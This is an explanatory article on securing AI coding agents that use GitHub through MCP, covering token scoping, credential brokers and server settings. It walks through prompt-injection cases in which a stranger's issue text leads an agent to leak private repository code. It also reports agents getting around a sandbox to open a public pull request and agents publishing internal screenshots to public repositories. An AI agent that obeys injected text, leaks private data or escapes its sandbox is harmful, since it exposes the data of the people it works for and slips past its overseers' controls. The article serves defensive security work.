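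Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that works through a web browser. A user asks it to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else on GitLab. Nobody could have written this policy before the request. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the policy has to change, but the agent's context may already contain text from strangers. Clearing the context and working out a new policy from the new request alone would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. They leave open how to update the policy securely without that loss.

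The MCP server sits between the agent and the platform, so it could in principle add the missing inputs. But GitHub's server mainly forwards calls, and the calls do not describe Ana's task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials so that the agent never handles them. This makes the token harder to steal, but the Invariant attack does not involve stealing the token. An intermediary that forwards every well-formed call will also forward the harmful ones.

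Without such a check, the model has to judge whether the task needs the data. According to Invariant Labs, Claude 4 Opus was a recent model with extensive safety training, yet it followed a fairly simple prompt injection. Better models may resist more injections, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this cannot provide the kind of guarantee security engineers want, because a monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it works.

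Developers also can't just train the model to ignore instructions in what it reads. An agent summarising an issue may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly decide to summarise both. Text written by someone else has changed the agent's plan, as it would in an injection. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the two cases differ in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers handle a similar problem with scripts from other sites, but browsers track the address each script came from and can confine it. An agent program may keep no reliable record of which passage in the model's context led to which call.

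### Is it only an over-broad token?

Many programmers thought the demonstration proved little. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a Hacker News discussion, the user losvedir argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should expect it to do whatever that credential allows. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, and the attack would fail with a token limited to a single repository. Another user, mirzap, questioned whether it was an exploit, since the owner had given the agent access to the private data.

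Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural. It says the server's code is not at fault, any agent that uses the server is exposed, and GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by changing the server. But the two sides partly agree. Invariant's post recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, and Beurer-Kellner said in the Hacker News discussion that overly broad tokens are one of the issues. But he objected that people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time, so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model.

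Other comments in *GitHub MCP exploited* support his point. One user imagined someone looking at GitHub's 20 to 30 separate permissions, giving up and creating a classic token with access to everything. Another replied that they had done this. These are anecdotes from a self-selected group, but they give a plausible reason why the safer token goes unused.

Ana's original task supports the argument about tokens. With the fine-grained token that covers only issues in `acme/site`, her agent cannot fetch the billing code, whatever issue 14 contains. The same is true of the demonstration, where the owner had asked about the issues in one public repository. A stranger could still get the agent to mislabel issues or post nonsense, but the agent would have no access to secrets.

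Now suppose that issue 14 is a real report from a customer Acme charged twice. Ana asks her agent to find the cause in `acme/billing` and reply in the issue. The agent has to read the customer's report and private code, then post a public reply, so even the narrowest workable token must allow all three. If someone comments on the issue with instructions to include a password from the billing code in the reply, the agent can follow them without exceeding its permissions.

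A narrower token can't prevent the leak in this version of the task. GitHub's fine-grained tokens grant access to whole repositories, and even if they could be limited to single files, Ana would not know which file contained the fault until the agent had looked for it. Invariant Labs suggests allowing an agent only one repository per session, which would stop the leak but would also stop the agent from doing the job.

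The token argument is right about tasks that don't need private data, which may well be most tasks. Invariant's argument holds for tasks that combine private data, outside text and a public reply. Invariant's demonstration is a poor example of such a task, because the owner's request didn't need private data.

Even where a narrow grant would be enough, someone has to decide what it should contain. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad token, valid for a task but with no limit on actions or resources, with tokens that list the permitted actions and resources. The service checks each request against the list, which the model cannot extend. But the researchers wrote and reviewed the permissions for each task themselves, and the paper states that it does not derive them from the user's request. At Acme, Ana would have to write and review the permissions for each task, or rely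 on software to do it.

The same study includes tokens tied to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies a token cannot use it. These tokens passed all eight planned tests, which covered stolen tokens, replayed requests and attempts to exceed the permitted actions. But tying a token to a key would not have stopped the Invariant attack, because the requests came from the program that was supposed to hold the token.

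### Leaks without an attacker

A check that ignores the task and the destination also lets through an agent's own mistakes. *Permitted but Unauthorized* reports such a failure in a competitive multi-agent setting, where the monitor overseeing delegated work missed harm caused by an authorised action. A less artificial case comes from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who runs an open site where AI agents publish assessments of current events. His article *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an agent that apparently also had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal platform. The agent found relevant material there and published an assessment based on it, crediting the source correctly.

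In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model had got around its sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access, and opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, but the GitHub project's instructions called for a pull request.

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents spread secrets during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The agents did 147 tasks using eight MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, git and a web browser. The researchers planted canaries, which are fake passwords and keys in realistic formats, in the material. Whenever an agent read a canary and later wrote it across a trust boundary, such as from a database to a file, a program could detect it by matching the text.

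Some tasks can't be done without copying secrets, for instance when the user says to copy everything in a folder. Li and colleagues labelled these tasks before running any experiments and excluded them from their main measure. The remaining tasks asked for outputs such as a report, a summary or a script, which the agent could have written without including the secrets. Li and colleagues call it policy-violating when a canary still appears in the output.

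| Model | Runs that spread a secret, all tasks | Runs that spread a secret the task did not require |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% |

These figures come from the runs with realistic secrets in the workspace. The full benchmark has 3,615 recorded runs, including ones with test credentials or other fake secrets.

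How often agents spread secrets depended heavily on the route the data took. With GPT-5.4, a secret spread in 74.4% of runs that moved material from a web page to local storage, 15.4% of runs that reviewed a project's git history, and none of the runs where the agent only came across secrets while doing something else. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages lead to more leaks because they arrive as one block of text, whereas an agent using a database can leave out the password column. Better task performance did not mean fewer leaks, since MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and also spread the most secrets.

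Tool permissions would not have helped, because the tasks require both reading and writing. Adding a general privacy reminder to the model's instructions had little effect. Detailed rules with examples cut GPT-5.4's policy-violation rate from 13.9% to 0.3%, with no loss in completed tasks. For MiniMax-M2.7, the same rules reduced the rate across all tasks only from 50.9% to 26.9%. Li and colleagues also tried a guard that blocked writes containing secrets the agent had read earlier. In a small trial with one model, using only the web-page route, the guard reduced unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%.

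These rates can't be applied directly to GitHub because the tasks were synthetic, none of the eight servers connected to a code hosting platform, and many of the "leaks" were copies between places on the same machine. The measure also depends on the researchers' view of which tasks require the secret, although two outside annotators later agreed with each other on 138 of the 147 tasks. But text matching undercounts exposure because it misses secrets that the agent has paraphrased or encoded. The study is good evidence that agents carry secrets across boundaries without any attacker, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in real workplaces.

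Secrets also reach public repositories through agents' own files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a Claude Code settings file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the file to store commands that the user has permanently approved. Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed real secrets. A rule meant to keep the file out of git is not copied with the project, so it may be missing on another machine.

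In the largest reported case, the security company Glow said in September 2026 that it had found over 13,000 internal images from developers at more than 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Glow's *PixelLeak* traces them to an ordinary request, in which a developer asks an agent to change how a screen looks and show reviewers screenshots from before and after. People can attach images to a pull request in the browser, but GitHub's command-line program had no such option. So agents created public repositories, put the images there and linked to them from the private pull request.

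At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images showed a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week. They put more than 1,000 screen images and videos online, and some of these revealed features that the company would not release for weeks or even months.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, using a test version of the game Minesweeper. According to the agent's reasoning, images from a private repository would not display for reviewers, and the user wanted no extra files in the project. Hosting the images in a new public repository avoided both problems. The reasoning Glow quotes contains nothing about who else could see them.

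If Ana's agent did this with a picture of Acme's billing screen, GitHub's check would pass because Ana may create repositories in her own account. GitHub would have no earlier read of `acme/billing` to compare with, since the picture came from a program running on her laptop. Acme's administrators might not notice the new repository, because it would be outside Acme's GitHub organisation. According to Glow, 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames.

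The evidence has some large gaps. The Japanese news site Mynavi News notes that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders downloaded any (Mynavi News, *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード*, 2026). Glow, which sells security software, does not name the organisations, so its totals are hard to check. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* and Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* repeat Glow's figures without adding independent evidence.

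It is also unclear how many of the images an agent decided to publish on its own. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Glow says that agents found and used it at several large organisations, but elsewhere a developer may have chosen it. Mynavi News notes that the upload method at the remaining organisations is unknown.

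GitHub had removed part of the original obstacle on 1 September, four weeks before Glow's report, by adding a command-line option for attaching files to pull requests, issues and comments. The option requires write access to the repository and does not work with GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, so some agents still have no direct way to attach the picture. A token that cannot create repositories would at least stop them from making a new public one.

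## Giving the agent fewer permissions and fewer tools

An agent that cannot read `acme/billing` cannot leak it, whatever a stranger writes in issue 14. Ana could restrict the agent's access by creating a separate fine-grained token for each task, but people often use one broad token instead. Acme could automate this with a program that fetches a narrow token whenever a task starts.

### A token for one task

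Such a program is a credential broker. It holds a powerful long-lived credential and uses it to obtain weak short-lived ones. At Acme, the broker would hold the private key of the GitHub App that the company has installed on `site`, `billing` and `payroll`. Ana's task would then go like this:

1. Ana picks "sort issues" from the broker's list of tasks and names `acme/site`.
2. The broker checks that Ana herself has access to that repository, since GitHub does not check this for an installation token.
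3. The broker looks up "sort issues" in a table that Acme's administrators wrote, and asks GitHub for an installation token with the permissions listed there.
4. The broker hands the token to the MCP server, which runs in a place the agent cannot read. The agent gets a connection to the MCP server and never the token.
5. When the task ends, the broker revokes the token. If the broker crashes first, the token expires within an hour anyway.

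The request in step 3 contains only this:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["site"],
  "permissions": { "issues": "write" }
}
```

Permission to write issues includes permission to read them. In the notation used earlier, P ∩ R now has just two pairs, (read issues, `acme/site`) and (write issues, `acme/site`).

The model takes no part in the first three steps. If it could fill in the list of repositories, text written by a stranger could influence that list, and the broker would become another confused deputy.

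| Step in the leak | What it takes | Result with the task token |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens issue 14 | An account on GitHub | Succeeds |
| The agent reads issue 14 | Read issues in `acme/site` | Succeeds |
| The agent fetches the billing code | Read code in `acme/billing` | GitHub refuses |
| The agent opens a pull request in `acme/site` | Write code and pull requests in `acme/site` | GitHub refuses |
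| The agent posts a comment on issue 14 | Write issues in `acme/site` | Succeeds |

The attempted leak fails at the third step. The last row matters because the agent can put anything it has read into the public comment. The token keeps the billing code out of the agent's context only if the agent has no other way to read that code.

A token's short lifetime offers less protection than its narrow permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens to reduce the harm from leaked ones, and a thief can't use a token after it expires. But an injected instruction takes effect during the task, while the token still works. An agent that makes several calls a minute can make hundreds with a token that lasts an hour.

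An attacker who takes over the broker gets far more access than Ana's agent had, because the broker's key can produce tokens for all three repositories, including the payroll one. Acme therefore has to keep the broker simple and run it on a machine where no agent runs.

### When the task needs a second repository

Suppose again that issue 14 is a real report from a customer Acme charged twice. The agent has to look in `acme/billing` for the cause, so the broker has to obtain new permissions. GitHub applies every permission in an installation token to every repository the token covers. If the broker requested a single token for both repositories that can write issues and read code, the agent would also get permission to write issues in `acme/billing`, which it doesn't need.

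Two tokens fit the task better, one for writing issues in `acme/site` and one for reading code in `acme/billing`. The MCP server picks the token for the repository in each call, as Hardy's compiler would have used one ticket for each file. This removes the unneeded write access, but the agent can still read private code and post publicly.

The harder problem is deciding who approves the second token. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that agents' tasks may need more privileges as new information becomes available. If the broker grants whatever the agent asks for, a stranger can write that the cause of a bug lies in `acme/billing`, and the agent will request access to investigate the bug and get it. If the broker asks Ana, the task stops until she answers. She also has to judge a request that may look the same whether a customer's honest report or an attack prompted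 it.

Acme could instead start a second agent with a token for `acme/billing` only and a question that Ana wrote herself. The second agent reports to Ana, and she decides what to tell the customer. Neither agent has both the private code and a way to publish it. But the second agent starts without the first one's context, and Ana has to relay the answer herself. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a single customer report, but with fifty a day Acme would probably look for another approach.

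Administrators may be tempted to avoid the interruptions by adding `acme/billing` to the table entry for sorting issues, because one such task once needed it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how permissions accumulate in a similar way in MCP servers, where developers request additional scopes for new features and leave the permissions in place after retiring those features.

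### Keeping credentials out of the local sandbox

A narrow token does little to limit an agent that can find a token with broader permissions on the same laptop. GitHub advises people who run its MCP server to put the token in an environment variable or a file, and to restrict the file's permissions so that only its owner can read it. This protects the token from other users of the machine, but an agent that runs commands under Ana's account can still read the file because the operating system treats the agent as its owner.

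The operating system therefore has to enforce the boundary that keeps the token out of the agent's reach. The agent can run in a sandbox, such as a container or a separate user account, while the MCP server and its token stay outside. Ana's SSH keys, her stored `gh` login and any saved Git passwords should also stay outside. Giving the sandbox access to a helper program that signs her in without revealing her key is no safer than sharing the key itself, because the agent can still use the key through the program.

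Git makes it fairly practical to keep credentials away from the agent. Every working copy contains the project's history, so an agent can read old versions, compare changes, create branches and commit its work without a credential. It needs one only to fetch from the platform or upload to it. A program outside the sandbox can do both for the agent, and can refuse to upload to any repository or branch other than the one Ana chose. GitHub's agentic workflows use a related approach, keeping the credentials for writing in a different job from the agent.

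Ana also has to keep her copy of `acme/billing` outside the sandbox. An agent needs no token to read files on disk, so one that sorts issues with the narrowest possible token could otherwise still open that folder and paste the code into a public comment.

Without credentials, an agent cannot itself download the private packages that some projects need for their builds. The sandbox's network access is a separate problem, because an agent can send text to a website without logging in.

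### What the GitHub MCP server can switch off

Administrators who cannot change an agent's token can still limit its tools. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* describes how to choose toolsets (groups of related tools), select individual tools, exclude tools, or switch on a read-only mode. Users set these options in request headers for the server that GitHub hosts, or in command-line flags and environment variables for a copy they run themselves.

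GitHub introduced the selection of individual tools mainly to save space in the model's context. Someone who needs one tool for reading files and one for reading pull requests would otherwise load two toolsets with 27 tools between them. According to GitHub, loading only three to ten of the most-used tools takes up about 60 to 90% less context than loading the default toolsets. The same setting also removes abilities. For sorting issues, Ana could use:

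```json
{
  "X-MCP-Tools": "list_issues,issue_read,issue_write"
}
```

With this setting, Ana's agent could no longer fetch files or open pull requests through this server, even with her classic token. But the setting does not restrict which repository the agent names when it calls a tool, so the agent could still read the issues in `acme/billing`, where Ana's colleagues may discuss customers by name, and copy them into a comment in `acme/site`.

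Tool exclusion and read-only mode override the other options. The server leaves out an excluded tool even if another setting enables it, and read-only mode removes every tool that writes. Read-only mode would have stopped the pull request in the Invariant demonstration. It would also stop Ana's agent from setting labels, and it does not keep private material out of the model's context. An agent that also has a web tool, or another MCP server that can send text out, could use that to publish what it reads from this server.

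A server in dynamic mode starts with only three tools, but one of them lets the model enable more toolsets, so the short starting list does not restrict the agent. Text written by a stranger could lead the model to enable a toolset. The short list does save context, and GitHub describes the mode as a way to let the model discover toolsets as needed.

#### Hidden tools

Scope filtering shortens the agent's tool list without reducing its authority. GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* explains that when the server starts with a classic token, it gets the token's scopes from GitHub and hides the tools that need other scopes. With Ana's `repo` scope, for example, it hides tools that need `admin:org`, `project` or `notifications`. This prevents some failed calls, but GitHub would have rejected those calls anyway.

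The server does not filter tools for fine-grained tokens or app tokens, because GitHub does not report their permissions as scopes. It shows every tool in the selected toolsets and leaves GitHub's API to enforce the permissions. If Ana switches from her classic token to a fine-grained token that covers only issues in `acme/site`, the agent's tool list may therefore get longer while its access shrinks. In that case, an administrator who chose the set-up with the shorter tool list would give the agent more access.

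Filtering also has deliberate gaps. Tools that only read repositories stay visible whatever the token's scopes, because they work on public repositories without a login. If the server can't look up the scopes, for instance because of a network fault, it logs a warning and shows all the tools. This is reasonable because filtering is meant as a convenience, though it would be a poor choice for a security control.

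#### Secrets in the arguments

Secret scanning on GitHub's hosted server checks the inputs of all the agent's tool calls that involve public repositories, and blocks a call if it recognises a secret such as a password or an access key. GitHub has since extended the check to private repositories with its Advanced Security product. According to GitHub, users see an option to bypass the block only if push protection (the general check for secrets in uploads) is on for the repository or their own account.

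This control comes closest of any on the server to checking the data itself. It would catch an agent that pasted a key from the billing code into a public comment, but it would probably have missed everything in the Invariant demonstration, where the leaked details looked like ordinary text. GitHub states that the feature won't stop leaks of data that isn't secret in this sense, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan.

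| Control | Denies or hides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or excluding tools | Denies, on this server | Every repository the token covers, through the remaining tools |
| Read-only mode | Denies, on this server | Reading private material, and writing by other routes |
| Dynamic mode | Hides until the model asks | Every toolset the model can enable |
| Scope filtering | Hides | Everything the token allows |
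| Secret scanning | Denies, on the hosted server | Private text that contains no recognisable secret |
| The token's own permissions | Denies, by every route | Everything within those permissions |

The server's restrictions apply only to calls that pass through it. If the agent can also run `gh` with Ana's login, it can still open a pull request when the MCP server excludes `create_pull_request`. An agent that can edit the configuration file may also be able to remove the restriction, with the change taking effect the next time the program starts. A separate lockdown mode limits whose text the server returns from public repositories, so it addresses the instructions the agent reads rather than its permissions.

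### What the protocol requires

GitHub's settings apply to one server, while Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the protocol's rules for how a client and any server should handle tokens. These rules come from the July 2026 version, which is still current. According to Model Context Protocol, the next version should appear on 30 March 2027.

The rules are optional, and they cover only servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on Ana's laptop and exchanges messages directly with the agent program should take its credentials from its environment instead. The rules therefore don't cover her original set-up, which had a classic token in an environment variable.

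When a client sends a request without a token, a web server that does follow them replies with an error that points to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for it. The reply should also list the scopes the request needs. The client then opens the user's browser, and once the user agrees, the client receives a token to attach to its later requests.

When the client asks for a token, it has to name the MCP server the token is for, and that server has to reject any token that was not issued for it. Suppose Ana's agent also uses a calendar server from a small vendor. A dishonest vendor can't take the token it receives from Ana's agent and use it on another company's MCP server. This protection works only if the authorisation server can bind tokens to a specific MCP server.

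An MCP server must also not forward the client's token to the service behind it, and must instead obtain a separate token for that service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding the token would let clients bypass limits the server is supposed to impose and leave misleading logs, because the service could not identify which program had sent a request.

GitHub's practice seems to conflict somewhat with this rule. Its hosted server accepts a personal access token in the request, and GitHub has described a mode in which companies run a shared server "with OAuth token forwarding", which sounds like the practice the protocol forbids. The risk may be smaller when GitHub runs both the MCP server and the API behind it, but that reasoning does not apply to a server that a customer runs.

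#### Asking for more scopes

When a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should refuse the call and list the required scopes. The client should then request a new token from the authorisation server, a process known as step-up authorisation. This allows an agent to start with very few permissions and add more only when a task needs them.

The permissions tend to accumulate, however. The client should ask for everything it had requested before as well as the new scopes, so that it doesn't lose access it needs elsewhere. If Tₖ is the set of scopes after k requests and Cₖ is the set in the server's latest refusal, then:

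`Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ ∪ Cₖ`

The set of scopes never shrinks as long as the client follows this rule and the user keeps agreeing. A scope that Ana approved on Monday for work on billing could still be in the token on Tuesday, when her agent sorts issues filed by a stranger. A broker that requests a new token for each task doesn't carry over scopes from earlier tasks.

A server must ask for at least the scopes that the current operation needs, but it may also add related scopes, or ones it expects the client to need soon, to spare the user another prompt. If the first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope that the server advertises. This fallback is one reason not to advertise every possible scope, which the documentation calls a mistake.

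Step-up would not have helped Ana. GitHub's `repo` scope covers all her repositories, so the server has no further scope to request when the agent moves from `acme/site` to `acme/billing`. The protocol lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so it could define a separate scope for each repository. But GitHub's documentation describes challenges for ordinary OAuth scopes, which are much broader.

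The protocol leaves the server's developer to decide what a scope means, which user may open which repository, and how the server should limit its own token for the service behind it. One common mistake listed in the documentation is treating the scopes in a token as sufficient "without server-side authorization logic". None of the rules require the server to have any information about the user's task.

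The protocol's documents also use "confused deputy" for a login attack that doesn't involve a model following a stranger's text. Some MCP servers log in to an outside service as a single app on behalf of all their users. If a user's browser has a record of the user approving that app, the outside service may skip the consent screen, and an attacker who gets the user to click on a crafted link can gain access in the user's name. Such servers must therefore ask for the user's consent separately for each client program. This protects the login but doesn't stop an agent that has logged in properly from misusing its access.

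### When the tool server's own boundary fails

A restriction inside a tool server works only if the server's code enforces it correctly. The Model Context Protocol project publishes a reference server called `mcp-server-git`, which gives agents tools for Git repositories on the local machine. Its `--repository` option was supposed to confine the agent to a single repository but failed to do so, as the public vulnerability record CVE-2025-68145 describes.

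Each tool call includes the path of the repository to work on. In affected versions, the server did not check that this path was inside the repository named at start-up. If Ana had started the server for her copy of `acme/site`, a call could have given the path of her copy of `acme/billing`, and the server would have carried it out. The maintainers patched the flaw in December 2025. The corrected server follows any links in both paths to find their real locations, then compares them before it runs a Git operation.

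The administrator had set the limit correctly, but the server did not check each access against it, which violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. The access token could not have prevented this, because the files were already on the laptop. Model Context Protocol warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client program, and recommends running them in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. If the sandbox had contained only `acme/site`, the missing check would not have exposed any other files.

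Even so, the maintainers could fix this server with a comparison of two paths because its tools are typed. Each tool does one kind of operation and has named arguments, so the server knows which argument is the repository:

```json
{
  "name": "git_log",
  "arguments": { "repo_path": "/home/ana/site", "max_count": 10 }
}
```

An agent with an unrestricted command line sends strings that a shell interprets. To limit the agent as typed tools do, a checker would have to work out what each string will do. This is difficult because a shell can join several commands, change directory partway through and fill in variables. Git also has options that select another repository, and settings inside a repository can make Git start other programs. A rule that blocks strings containing `git push` does not block `gh`, or a short script that sends the same data to GitHub's API. Typed tools avoid most of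 these problems, provided that the server does not paste the arguments directly into a command line, where a mishandled value can be read as an option.

Some tools are hard to restrict by name alone. `search_code` in GitHub's server takes a query in which the model can write `repo:acme/billing` or `org:acme`, or name no repository. A rule that keeps searches within `acme/site` therefore has to parse GitHub's search syntax. `issue_write` handles more than one operation, so a rule that allows the agent to label issues but not open new ones must check the arguments as well as the tool's name. GitHub has been merging tools to save context, and has roughly halved the context its Projects tools use. The merged set still has separate tools for reading and writing, which read-only mode relies on, but finer distinctions are now made in the arguments.

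### How common is excess privilege?

Researchers have measured what MCP servers can do, which is easier than measuring which of those abilities they don't need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search the code of 2,562 MCP applications in 23 categories for calls to sensitive operating system and network functions.

Network functions appeared in 1,438 servers (56%) and system functions in 1,237 (48%). File and memory functions were less common. Developer tools were among the heaviest users, and less popular servers often contained a disproportionate share of high-risk operations. In case studies, weak separation of privileges allowed attackers to gain further privileges or tamper with data.

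These numbers support the paper's call for privilege management, but they don't measure how many servers have more privileges than they need. A server that fetches issues from GitHub has to use the network, and would count towards the 56% even if it did nothing else. Code analysis also finds functions that a server contains but may never run. The numbers describe what the server program can do on its own machine, so they don't include the access its tokens provide. A server that can do very little on its own machine can still hold a token for every repository in a company.

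A program has excess permissions when it may do more than its purpose requires, so somebody has to state the purpose. *MCP-38* gives the example of a file tool that can read and write the whole home directory but needs only one project folder. It also points out that an agent with several tools gives an attacker the combined permissions of all of them, so reviewing each server separately can miss a dangerous combination.

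*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a toolkit that looks for risky abilities in two ways. It searches Python servers' source code for known patterns. It also runs a server in a container, sends it varied inputs and monitors its behaviour at the operating-system level. The second method can reveal only what the server does in response to the inputs tried. A person still has to decide whether a tool needs the abilities found, such as a file tool's ability to open files.

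Studies of servers in actual use have looked at different faults. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 servers on the public internet, most of which lacked OAuth credentials. That fault concerns who can reach a server, but a server that requires a login can still hold far too much authority. The two faults make each other worse, because if a server with no login holds a company's GitHub token, anyone who finds the server may be able to use that token's permissions. *Exposed by Design* also reports its own full tests of 414 of 640 confirmed servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities received identifiers in GitHub's advisory system.

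None of these studies counts how many agents on code hosting platforms hold tokens that are too broad for their tasks. A company with a broker could measure this by comparing the broker's records of the permissions it issued for each task with the MCP server's log of the permissions the agent used. If Acme's agents had permission to read code on every issue-sorting task for three months and never fetched a file, the administrators could remove that permission from the table.

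## Agents that run inside the platform's automation

So far, Ana has started every task herself. Acme could instead have the platform start the agent whenever someone opens an issue in `acme/site`, so that new issues get their labels while Ana is asleep. The agent would run on a machine without her SSH keys or her copy of `acme/billing`. But a stranger would decide when the agent runs and write much of what it reads.

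### How a stranger starts a run

GitHub runs workflows through GitHub Actions, which Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. A file in the repository lists the events that start the workflow, such as a new issue, a comment, a pull request or a scheduled time. When one occurs, GitHub creates a run of one or more jobs, and each job carries out its steps on a machine called a runner. The run receives a record of the event, which for a new issue includes its title and text, and the workflow's author can insert either into a script or a prompt.

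The stranger who opens issue 14 can read `acme/site` and write issues there. The run can do whatever its token allows, and it can also use secrets Acme has stored for its workflows. The stranger's rights don't limit the run, because the `GITHUB_TOKEN` represents an app and its permissions don't depend on a user's rights.

Even before agents, automation could run with more rights than the person who triggered it. A workflow that thanks people for their first bug report has to post a comment no matter who filed the report. Maintainers could accept this difference in rights because they had written every command in advance and the stranger only supplied data. With an agent, that data can affect which commands run.

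According to Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator*, GitHub separates workflow runs on public repositories into privileged runs, which use the repository's own branches and can access secrets, and unprivileged runs for forks. Without this separation, an outsider could propose code that prints the secrets. Workflows started by an issue or a comment are privileged, because issues and comments contain no code for the runner to execute. For pull requests, the `pull_request_target` trigger makes secrets available even when the change comes from a fork. This trigger is tempting for anyone running an agent, because the key for the model is usually one of those secrets.

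### Who may start a run, and what the run may read

A workflow can check who started it, or limit what it reads after it starts. People sometimes treat the check as a substitute for the limit.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own system for agents, makes the first check with its `roles` setting. By default, only people with the admin, maintainer or write role can trigger a run, according to Libre-Chip's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a copy of GitHub's instructions. Workflow authors can also have GitHub skip a run before the agent starts, based on the issue or comment author's connection to the repository, according to GitHub's *Example*. Acme would have to relax the default because it wants the agent to sort issues from strangers.

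Once the run has started, its token has the same permissions whoever triggered it. The trigger check can also apply to the wrong person, because the person who causes an event often didn't write the text that the agent reads:

| Event that starts the run | Who triggers it | Whose text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | The stranger | The stranger's |
| Ana assigns the issue to a colleague | Ana | The stranger's |
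| Ana asks the agent for help in a comment | Ana | Ana's, and often the rest of the discussion |
| A nightly schedule | Nobody | That of anyone with an open issue |

In the second row, a check on the trigger allows the run because Ana has write access, but she may only have glanced at the issue's title.

Khan describes a similar gap. GitHub had begun requiring approval for workflow runs that its Copilot agent triggered, but other people could still trigger workflows that Copilot had created.

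### Injection through workflows

Wang and colleagues use the term agentic workflow injection for attacks in which an outsider's text reaches an agent in a workflow and influences what happens under the workflow's authority. Their main example is a simplified version of a workflow from OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. The workflow does almost the same work as Ana's agent. The first job puts the title and text of a new issue into a prompt and asks Codex to choose labels. The second job takes the answer and runs a command that adds those labels to the issue.

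The stranger's text can cause harm here in two ways. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, it changes what the agent does with its own tools, as in the Invariant demonstration. In the prompt-to-script pattern, it changes the agent's answer, which an ordinary script later acts on, so even an agent with no tools could cause a change. A labelling script may at worst apply a wrong label, but other workflows use a model's answer to decide what to publish or run.

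Programmers guard against script injection, where an attacker gets valid code into a command, by making the shell treat outside text as plain data. Like the equivalent precaution against SQL injection, this does not work for a language model, so it protects only the second job.

#### Counting the components

Many workflows share packaged steps, which GitHub calls actions. Wang and colleagues collected 1,033 candidate "AI-assisted" actions from GitHub's marketplace and searches, and examined how each could contribute to such an attack.

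| Property | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an agent that can act, for example by editing files | 160 | 15.5% |
| Calls a language model without giving it such abilities | 572 | 55.4% |
| Does not use a language model | 301 | 29.1% |
| Accepts a prompt that can include outside text | 453 | 43.9% |
| Passes the model's output to later steps | 371 | 35.9% |
| Offers explicit control over who may invoke it | 21 | 2.0% |

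The 21 actions in the last row suggest that workflow authors rarely get a ready-made check on the caller. That doesn't mean 98% of these workflows run for anybody, because almost a third of the actions have no model to protect, and a workflow can do its own check before it reaches the action. A language model helped infer the properties, mostly from each action's published interface, so the count could also miss an action that always checks its caller but offers no setting for it.

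#### Finding vulnerable workflows

To look for actual vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues built a program called TaintAWI. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through a program to see where the data can end up. TaintAWI doesn't run the workflows. It works from their files:

1. For each action, it records which inputs become part of a prompt, which outputs come from the model, what the agent can do and who may invoke it.
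2. It converts each workflow file into a structured description of its triggers, its jobs and the data that each step takes in and gives out.
3. It links these into a graph, including connections between different jobs.
4. It marks the text that outsiders control, such as issue titles, and follows the marks. A mark that reaches an agent's prompt may indicate the first pattern. A mark that passes through a model's answer into a later script may indicate the second.

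Earlier tools for checking workflows did not track data through a model. TaintAWI has to treat anything in the prompt as something the model's answer may depend on.

The researchers applied it to 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and they confirmed that 496 were exploitable by an outsider who can post issues, comments or pull requests but cannot change the workflow. Of these 496, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritised reporting 187 of the unknown cases and received 26 responses from maintainers, who accepted or fixed 24 cases.

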